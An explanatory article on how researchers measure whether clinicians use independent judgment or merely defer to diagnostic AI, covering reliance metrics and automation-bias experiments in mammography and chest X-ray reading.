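# Measuring whether clinicians exercise independent judgment over diagnostic AI

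## What independent judgment means and how it can be recorded

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's images, laboratory values or history and returns a finding, a probability or a suggested diagnosis. Hospitals use it to mark suspicious areas on mammograms and chest X-rays, to classify skin lesions and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In most of these uses, a clinician still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. Hospitals, regulators and patients rely on that clinician to catch the software's errors.

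Independent judgment means the clinician's own assessment of the case, which can differ from the AI's when the evidence warrants it. In nominal review, the clinician records a review but would have approved the AI's output whatever it was. Ordinary paperwork is a poor guide to which of the two took place. Suppose the AI reports no abnormality on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist signs a report that agrees. The signature is the same whether the radiologist searched the image and reached that conclusion or only glanced at the AI's result.

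That last clause is about what the radiologist would have signed had the AI's output been different, which nobody can observe for a single X-ray. Over many cases, though, an investigator can see what the clinician did when the AI was wrong. Researchers sometimes create such cases with a planted error, a recommendation they make wrong on purpose.

### The facts a record needs

To trace the AI's influence on a decision, an investigator needs to know, for each case, what the clinician decided before seeing the AI's output, what the AI advised, and what the final decision was. To judge whether any of these was right, the investigator also needs a reference standard, meaning the best available answer for the case, from a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts.

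In a yes-or-no question, each of the three decisions is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, lists all eight with the labels that competing schools give them. The table below follows that list. For each combination, it shows the label an investigator would assign without a record of the first decision and the label that such a record makes possible.

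| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Label without the first decision | Label with the first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None (agreement from the outset) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None (agreement from the outset) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None (agreement from the outset) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None (agreement from the outset) |
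| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |

The labels in the last column come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which excludes cases where the first decision matches the advice. If a radiologist thinks an X-ray is normal, sees that the AI's output is also "normal", and signs "normal", the final report would be the same whether the radiologist relied on the AI or ignored it. In two of the rows, the AI and the final report are both wrong. An investigator who doesn't know the first decision would call both cases over-reliance. But the radiologist may have abandoned a correct reading because of the AI, or may have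 made the same mistake unaided, and Schemmer and colleagues point out that the difference matters ethically.

Agreement from the outset is also very common, because most findings are absent in most patients. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with help from an AI tool. Their final diagnoses matched the AI on about nine findings in ten. But the AI flagged only 11% of findings as present, and the answer form started with every finding set to "no", so a participant who changed nothing would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time. Participants did change the form, marking 14% of findings as present, but the agreement figure alone could not have ruled out that they had left it untouched.

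### Sequential and concurrent reading

The order of work determines whether a clinician makes a first decision without the AI. In sequential reading, the clinician records a decision, then sees the AI's output and may revise the decision. In concurrent reading, the image and the AI's output appear together, so there is no unaided decision for a later audit to recover. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on images, lists reading order ("concurrent or second read") among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance.

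Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders by having 19 radiologists read the same 40 images, 11 radiologists concurrently and 8 sequentially. When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent readers reported it 71% of the time and the sequential readers 65%. A sharper test used the AI's cut-off, since a red flag appeared only where the AI's confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a reader would report the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the concurrent group and by 11 in the sequential group. The images do not change abruptly at 60%, so the flag must account for much of the jump. Comparing groups or cases on average in this way can detect the AI's influence without first decisions, but it cannot identify which reports the AI changed.

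Sequential reading also has a drawback as a measure of independent judgment, because writing down a first decision affects what people do next. The eight sequential readers assessed 10,560 findings and changed their minds on 70, about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. They were also less inclined than the concurrent readers to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have kept their first decisions partly out of independent judgment and partly out of reluctance to reopen a finished reading. On findings where experts seldom disagree, sequential readers did better than concurrent readers when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With 19 participants, these differences are suggestive at most. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not add time.

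The same experiment shows that a reference standard can be unreliable. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and they deliberately chose images on which those radiologists disagreed. Some of the "errors" that such a standard attributes to the AI or a reader are differences of expert opinion.

### Two clinicians with the same override rate

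A hospital that keeps only the AI's outputs and the signed reports can calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation, and the override rate, which is the share that differ from it. The two rates always add up to 100%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right 950 times and wrong 50 times. Clinician A and Clinician B each override it 50 times, so both have an override rate of 5%. Clinician A rejects 40 of the AI's wrong recommendations and 10 of its correct ones, which gives 950 − 10 + 40 = 980 correct decisions, or 98%. Clinician B rejects 3 wrong recommendations and 47 correct ones, which gives 950 − 47 + 3 = 906, or 90.6%. The AI alone scores 95%, so the hospital would make more correct decisions by using the AI's output without Clinician B's review.

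Clinician B's figures are close to what chance would produce. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in 50 randomly chosen cases would, on average, correct 2.5 of the AI's errors and finish with 90.5% accuracy. Yet an auditor who looked only at override rates would rate the two clinicians as equally vigilant.

With the reference standard, the auditor can distinguish the two clinicians by calculating how often each rejects wrong advice and correct advice. Clinician A rejected wrong advice in 40 of 50 cases (80%) and correct advice in 10 of 950 (about 1%). Clinician B rejected wrong advice in 3 of 50 cases (6%) and correct advice in 47 of 950 (about 5%). Over-reliance is following wrong advice, so its rate is 100% minus the rejection rate for wrong advice, or 20% for Clinician A and 94% for Clinician B. Under-reliance is failing to follow correct advice, so its rate equals the rejection rate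 for correct advice.

Researchers need to report how often clinicians accept correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a combined score can rise even when clinicians override no more of the wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received AI advice with or without written explanations. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

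### What the first decision adds

Suppose Clinician C reads the same 1,000 cases sequentially. Before seeing the AI's advice, Clinician C agrees with the AI in 900 cases, and both are right in 890 and wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 100, where the AI is right in 60 and Clinician C in 40. After seeing the advice, Clinician C switches to the AI's answer in 30 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and in 10 of the 40 where it is wrong, and changes nothing else. The table gives the standard measures for this record.

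| Measure | Formula | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all cases | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |
| Override rate | final decisions that differ from the advice ÷ all cases | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
| Over-reliance | wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Under-reliance | correct recommendations not followed ÷ all correct recommendations | 30 ÷ 950 = 3.2% |
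| Switch fraction | first decisions changed to match the advice ÷ first decisions that differed from it | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first decisions corrected after correct advice ÷ wrong first decisions that met correct advice | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct first decisions kept against wrong advice ÷ correct first decisions that met wrong advice | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |

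Clinician C was right in 930 cases unaided and in 950 after the advice, exactly the AI's own score.

The switch fraction corrects the main fault of the agreement rate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the agreement rate counts both people who already shared the AI's view and people who adopted it, while the switch fraction counts only those who adopted it. It still ignores whether they were right to switch. Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which separate disagreements by who was right. A clinician who always sided with whoever was correct would score 100% on both.

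Some advice is a number, such as a probability of sepsis or a drug dose, and then a clinician can move part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A doctor who first puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. If the doctor's first estimate already equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is undefined when the two agree from the outset. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix. The ideal weight depends on how accurate the doctor and the AI each are, and a Bayesian benchmark can be used to calculate it.

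Published rates of over-reliance should be compared with care because their denominators differ, and the same clinician's decisions on the same cases can produce different rates. In the table, the denominator is all wrong recommendations, which gives 40% for Clinician C. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which a clinician abandons a correct first decision to follow wrong advice, which Clinician C did in 10 of 40 cases, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis divide those same 10 cases by all 100 initial disagreements, which gives 10%.

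The two relative measures also need to be read together. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 lay people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two AI models. One model had been trained on balanced data and the other on data in which dengue was far too common. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. With the model trained on unbalanced data, most participants disregarded good and bad advice alike. Relative AI reliance fell from 0.55 to 0.12, while average relative self-reliance rose from 0.58 to 0.75. On its own, the rise in self-reliance would have looked like better resistance to bad advice.

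### Telling right advice from wrong

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both matter because most diseases are rare. Von Felten and colleagues cite the textbook case of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Among 10,000 women, the test flags 80 of the 100 who have cancer and 990 of the 9,900 who do not, so only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer.

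Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated for a clinician's overrides by treating an AI error as the disease and an override as a positive test. Clinician A then has a sensitivity to AI error of 80% and a specificity of about 99%, and Clinician B has 6% and 95%. When the AI errs in only one case in twenty, a clinician with 95% specificity can still make far more needless overrides than useful ones. Of Clinician B's 50 overrides, 47 were needless.

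Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, turns such a pair of rates into one number. The number is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the average signal and the average noise, in standard deviations, so that a d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell them apart. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice:

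d′ = Z(share of correct advice followed) − Z(share of wrong advice followed)

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Clinician A followed 98.9% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives 2.31 − (−0.84) = 3.15. Clinician B followed 95.1% of the correct advice and 94% of the wrong advice, which gives 1.65 − 1.55 = 0.10.

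A second quantity, the response bias or criterion, measures how readily people accept advice regardless of its quality. A new screen layout or a training course can change this readiness without making people any better at spotting errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that these shifts do not show up in the usual figures for accuracy and agreement.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, which was wrong in half of the cases by design. In the group that received no explanations, participants abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice about 28% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 71.87%) and a wrong answer for correct advice about 30% of the time (a relative AI reliance of 29.59%). Their accuracy slipped from 55.5% to 53.9%. The similarity of the two rates suggests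 that participants could not tell wrong advice from correct advice, although the researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues found somewhat better discrimination when they pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, including assessments of colonoscopy images and dermatologists' assessments of skin lesions. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so they accepted wrong advice in the other 20%. Those two averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.4, well below Clinician A's, though the comparison is loose because Clinician A's figure covers all recommendations and theirs covers only disagreements. The participants' main error was rejecting correct advice, which a hospital concerned only with rubber-stamping would have missed.

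All of these measures are imprecise for a single clinician because there are few AI errors to count. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a clinician who reads 100 cases sees about five wrong recommendations, and rejecting one more or one fewer changes the rejection rate for wrong recommendations by 20 percentage points. If the clinician rejects all five, d′ becomes infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. This correction makes d′ finite but adds no evidence about the clinician's judgment.

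Even a full record doesn't establish why a clinician accepted or rejected the AI's answer. A radiologist may switch to the AI's answer after looking again and seeing the nodule, or may keep the original answer without looking again. Researchers can still use the record to check whether clinicians switch when the AI is right and refuse when it is wrong.

### Trust is not reliance

Because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, asking clinicians whether they trust the AI would not show whether they rely on it, although asking would be much cheaper than measuring reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice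 is still the best option. A doctor short of time may likewise rely on a tool without trusting it.

Self-reported reliance on AI is related to actual reliance, but not closely enough to replace measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, but average trust was nearly the same (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so the change would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

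Researchers have been slow to settle on behavioural measures and have tested them mostly on people who are not clinicians. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results from 2018 onwards and found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten of these used relative AI reliance and 13 used some version of over-reliance. Twenty used sequential reading and 4 used concurrent reading, with some using both. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers. The review drew largely on computer-science venues and excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it probably missed many hospital studies. The studies it included tested the formulas on material such as hotel reviews, loan applications and bird photographs, with participants who had little training in the task and little to lose from a mistake. The same formulas can be applied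 to radiologists, but the typical values may differ because radiologists have years of practice, an established way of reading and patients who depend on their reports.

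## Mammography: what radiologists do when the AI is wrong

Breast screening is well suited to experiments on how radiologists respond to wrong AI advice. Radiologists read large numbers of similar images, a biopsy or a later screening round shows in most cases whether the patient had cancer, and software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for more than twenty years.

Many radiologists record their conclusion on a scale called BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 means the mammogram shows nothing abnormal, and category 2 means it shows something harmless. A category 3 finding is probably benign and usually calls for another image after some months. A category 4 finding is suspicious enough for a biopsy, and a category 5 finding is very probably cancer. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* explains that doctors use the category to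 decide what happens next, although it is not a diagnosis. Moving a woman from category 3 to category 4 can mean a biopsy now instead of a repeat image later.

### Planted errors in the suggested category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms while a purported AI system suggested a category for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows each group's average accuracy, and the last column shows the highest share of wrong suggestions the group could have followed.

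| Experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Wrong suggestions followed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is an upper limit because the scale has more than two categories, so a radiologist who got a case wrong after a wrong suggestion may have chosen a different wrong category. When the suggestion was correct, the rate of following it equals the rate of correct answers. Inexperienced radiologists therefore chose the suggested category 79.7% of the time when it was right and at most 80.2% of the time when it was wrong. If the true second figure is near 80.2%, they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones (a d′ of about zero). The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience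 according to RSNA, had a d′ of at least 0.8.

Every group departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so none simply copied the AI. A reviewer who always copied it would have scored 100% when its suggestions were correct and 0% when they were wrong.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused, because the experiment had no unaided reading. If the inexperienced radiologists would have categorised 60% of the twelve mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the mammograms were difficult and they would have managed only 30%, the drop was 10 points. Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because it does not readily explain why wrong answers would lean towards the suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too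 high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. That is a fair test of deference, since radiologists who believe the system is real have the same reason to follow it as they would a real product. But the researchers chose which images got wrong suggestions, whereas a real product errs more on some kinds of image than on others. They also went straight from ten correct suggestions to a set in which 30% were wrong, and radiologists may behave differently when errors are rarer or when they have had time to learn a product's habits.

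A later experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan included the missing unaided readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI advice, then with both the advice and a heatmap of the areas that influenced the software. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed 65 of 180 wrong recommendations (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

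The 33.9% is the better evidence of influence, because it counts only correct answers that the radiologists abandoned. But it understates how often they abandoned them, since the 180 cases include some in which the first reading was already wrong. Recording a first decision evidently did little to protect these radiologists from the AI's errors. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17%, but the heatmap session came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time.

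Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, so researchers can compare responses to wrong advice from a machine and from a colleague, which neither experiment did. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers given an incorrect first opinion had roughly twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when it came from an AI rather than a human. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, and final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because it raised more false alarms. Radiologists can evidently be more sceptical of software than of each other, at least when they receive its output as a first reader's opinion.

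### Cancers the software did not mark

Screening software often marks regions of the image instead of proposing a category, so it can err by leaving a cancer unmarked. A radiologist can easily fail to recognize the missing mark as advice. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this kind of error in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, using an early computer-aided detection (CAD) product, the R2 ImageChecker. An earlier British trial had found that the product made no significant difference to readers' average sensitivity or specificity, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers responded to those errors.

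The researchers therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed, and gave them to 20 film readers along with the software's output. These readers' sensitivity was only 52%, so the researchers recruited 19 other readers to assess the same cases without the software, and their sensitivity was 68%. The gap was widest for cancers on mammograms that the software had not marked at all. Readers with the software recalled 21% of these women for further tests, compared with 46% for readers without it.

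The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The groups may have differed in more than the software. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly (81% against 90%) and slightly fewer of the healthy women (10% against 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both fit a group less inclined to recall anyone. Still, the 25-point gap on unmarked mammograms is much larger than the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, and most of it remained after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films (33% against 54%).

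Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways in which a missing mark could lead to a missed cancer. A reader might search an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly and never notice the abnormality, or might notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software had not marked it. The manufacturer had designed the product only to draw attention to possible abnormalities, so using it to dismiss them went beyond its purpose. Doing so still had some logic, because the software placed about two marks on the average case, most of them spurious, and an unmarked mammogram could therefore be more informative than a marked one.

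*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, describes a study that returned to this problem using current software from Lunit, a South Korean company. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases unaided and then assessed them again with the software six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. The group published its full paper in *Radiology* in July 2026.

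On the cancers that the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 of the 14 cancers to between 5 and 6. On the normal mammograms that it marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Wrong advice appears to have made the readers less accurate on the first group of cases and more accurate on the second. In both groups, however, the readers would have recalled fewer women. The median share recalled fell from 71% to 39% among women whose cancers the software missed, and from 79% to 61% among women whose normal mammograms it marked.

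| Cases on which the software was wrong | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers it missed | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| 14 normal mammograms it marked | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

Readers recalled fewer women in both groups, so one change in behaviour lowered sensitivity on the cancers and raised specificity on the normal mammograms.

AI marks on a normal mammogram could make a reader less likely to recall the woman, probably because of the suspicion scores shown with them. The software scored each region from 0 to 100 and displayed a mark for scores of 10 or more, and the researchers counted a normal mammogram with such marks as a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one example, a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall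 without AI, and two did so with it. A reader who had been worried about that image could reasonably take a score of 35 as reassurance. In such a case, the "false alarm" was closer to correct advice, and following it improved the result.

The figures do not support Hall's (2026) conclusion, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that the radiologists handled false alarms well and that their scepticism towards the AI's marks was reasonably well calibrated. Even with the AI, the median reader would have recalled 61% of the healthy women in this group, and the improvement may not have come from scepticism.

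Recalls fell by 14 points more on cancers the software had missed than on normal mammograms it had marked, so a general reluctance to recall does not explain the whole drop. The extra fall would be expected if readers were partly following the marks. A control group that read the cases twice without AI would make the evidence stronger, since every reader worked unaided first and might have become more selective the second time anyway.

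Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found the same fall in recalls on a larger set of cases. Three Swedish radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, assessed 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software. With the software, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, both moving towards the software's own figures of 69% and 96%. Those figures are for a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had chosen to match ordinary screening. Almost all the changed readings went from suspicious to normal. The first reader made 66 changes in that direction and 2 in the other, and the second made 102 and 4.

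By the usual statistical standard, the radiologists became better at their task with the AI. Their d′ for distinguishing cancers from normal mammograms, rather than right advice from wrong, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. However, they missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had detected without it, and detected 16 that they had missed without it. Some of the 39 might also have been missed in a second unaided reading. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that the radiologists most often abandoned a suspicion when they had rated it only category 3, and rarely when they had rated it 4 or 5. They gave way mainly where their own judgment was weakest, and were right to do so in roughly two cases out of three.

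### What eye tracking can show

Gaze could in principle separate the two explanations that Alberdi's group proposed, since a reader who never looks at a tumour differs from one who looks at it and dismisses it. The Nottingham group tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds and counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without. On normal mammograms that it marked, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without. (AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues report them for the false alarms.)

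The researchers, quoted by Hall, interpret the lower fixation rate as "reduced search effort" that led to undetected lesions. Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* and writes that eye tracking "explained the mechanism" and that the visual search "itself contracted".

These are large conclusions to draw from small differences. Over a 30-second reading, 0.47 fixations per second is about 14 fixations, and 0.44 is about 13. The missing fixation might matter if it would have landed on the tumour, but there is no way to tell from an average over the whole reading. Both differences were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not show that they caused a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The change in gaze and the missed cancers could also have a common cause, such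 as readers deciding sooner that an unmarked mammogram was normal.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support while looking at less of the breast. According to the summary on cancer.fr, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the lesion region with AI and 4.4 without. Total reading time hardly changed. An auditor who treated reduced coverage as a sign of nominal review would have misjudged these radiologists, who were searching more efficiently.

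Time spent looking at the lesion is more informative than an average over the whole image. Radiology researchers traditionally call a miss a recognition error if the reader looked at the abnormality too briefly, and a decision error if the reader looked long enough but dismissed it. *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, a study of chest X-rays, complicates this distinction with evidence that viewing time alone is not enough for detection and that tiny eye movements during a fixation also matter. Gaze data also show only where a radiologist looked, which is just part of judgment. A radiologist who studies a faint shadow for five seconds and then dismisses it because the software left it unmarked has still deferred to the software.

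### The category, the plan and the radiologist's confidence

The outcome an experiment measures affects how much influence it detects. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictitious breast cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as annual screening or biopsy. Because every case appeared with both good and bad advice, difficult cases could not distort the comparison the way they might have in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

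When residents were given misleading estimates, the share of correct plans fell from 84.0% to 67.3%, a statistically significant drop. The share of correct categories fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, just short of significance (p = 0.06). A researcher who had scored only the category might have reported no clear effect of wrong advice.

When residents chose the right category despite a misleading AI estimate, 19.4% still changed the plan to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers suggest from this that trainees judge independently when they classify a finding but defer to the AI when they decide what to do.

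The paper's totals contradict those percentages. In the 150 evaluations with misleading estimates, residents gave 93 correct categories and 101 correct plans. Evaluations with both answers right count equally towards both totals, so a wrong category with a right plan must have occurred in eight more evaluations than a right category with a wrong plan. Eight out of 150 is 5.3%. If 19.4% of the 93 (18 evaluations) had a right category and a wrong plan, then at least 26 of the 150 (17%) had a wrong category and a right plan. The falls of 16.7 and 10.7 points are safer evidence, but their margins of error overlap widely. The residents also did not record a decision before seeing the estimate, so there is no way to tell which of them changed a plan.

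Part of the difference may come from the residents' starting points, since a resident who already struggles to assign the category has fewer correct answers to lose. When the estimate was suitable, residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 92% of malignant cases but the right category in only 44%. Misleading estimates reduced these to 48% and 16%.

Fourth- and fifth-year residents were almost unaffected, choosing the correct plan in 90.7% of cases after suitable estimates and 89.3% after misleading ones. They did much better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, but their task was easier to check. The residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of images, and the misleading estimates differed from the suitable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Junior residents had a median confidence of 3 out of 5 in the misleading estimates and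 4 in the suitable ones, but they still chose the wrong plan more than half the time when given misleading ones.

AI can also change a radiologist's confidence without changing the BI-RADS category. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents assess 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw their first answers again together with the output of a commercial AI product. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and their confidence in 19.2%. They had to give a reason for each change, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that when only confidence had changed, the reason was trust in the AI rather than a re-examined finding in 83.4% of cases.

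The revisions helped on the whole. The residents' sensitivity for findings that an expert panel had rated category 4 or 5 rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. But Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reassessed the mammograms without AI, and residents with at most a year of breast imaging experience would probably have revised some of those 216 categories on a second look anyway.

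## Chest X-rays: comparing radiologists with an ideal use of the AI's probability

In the mammography experiments, radiologists often moved towards the AI's output, but the researchers had no standard for how far they should have moved. Not moving at all is also poor judgment if the AI is good. When radiologists and the AI both give probabilities, researchers can calculate the best estimate from combining them and compare it with what radiologists actually report.

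Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most recruited through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, academic software that gives a probability for each finding from the image alone. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

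Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai supplied the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with this panel. Patient records could not have supplied a fair standard, because many chest findings have no definitive test and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. The main results held when the researchers built the standard in other ways.

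The radiologists took part in one of three designs.

| Radiologists | Cases each | Exposure to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 cases in each of the four combinations of AI and history, no case twice |
| 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam | 60 | Every case in all four combinations, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every case without AI, then every case again with AI |

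Most of the 227 radiologists never saw the same case twice, so their answers show the AI's average effect but not how it changed a radiologist's view of a particular patient. The Vietnamese radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, so their answers do show this. They saw some cases first with AI and others first without it, so a second look cannot explain the difference, as it could in several of the mammography studies. They moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the two-week gaps kept the earlier probability from influencing their later answers. The researchers have published the data as Collab-CXR.

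### More information, no more accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues focused on two broad findings, airspace opacity (an abnormal white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each reader ranked cases. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random case with the finding than to a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own scored 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained information that was missing from the AI's.

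Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve average accuracy. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer. The clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the panel's answer by 4.0%.

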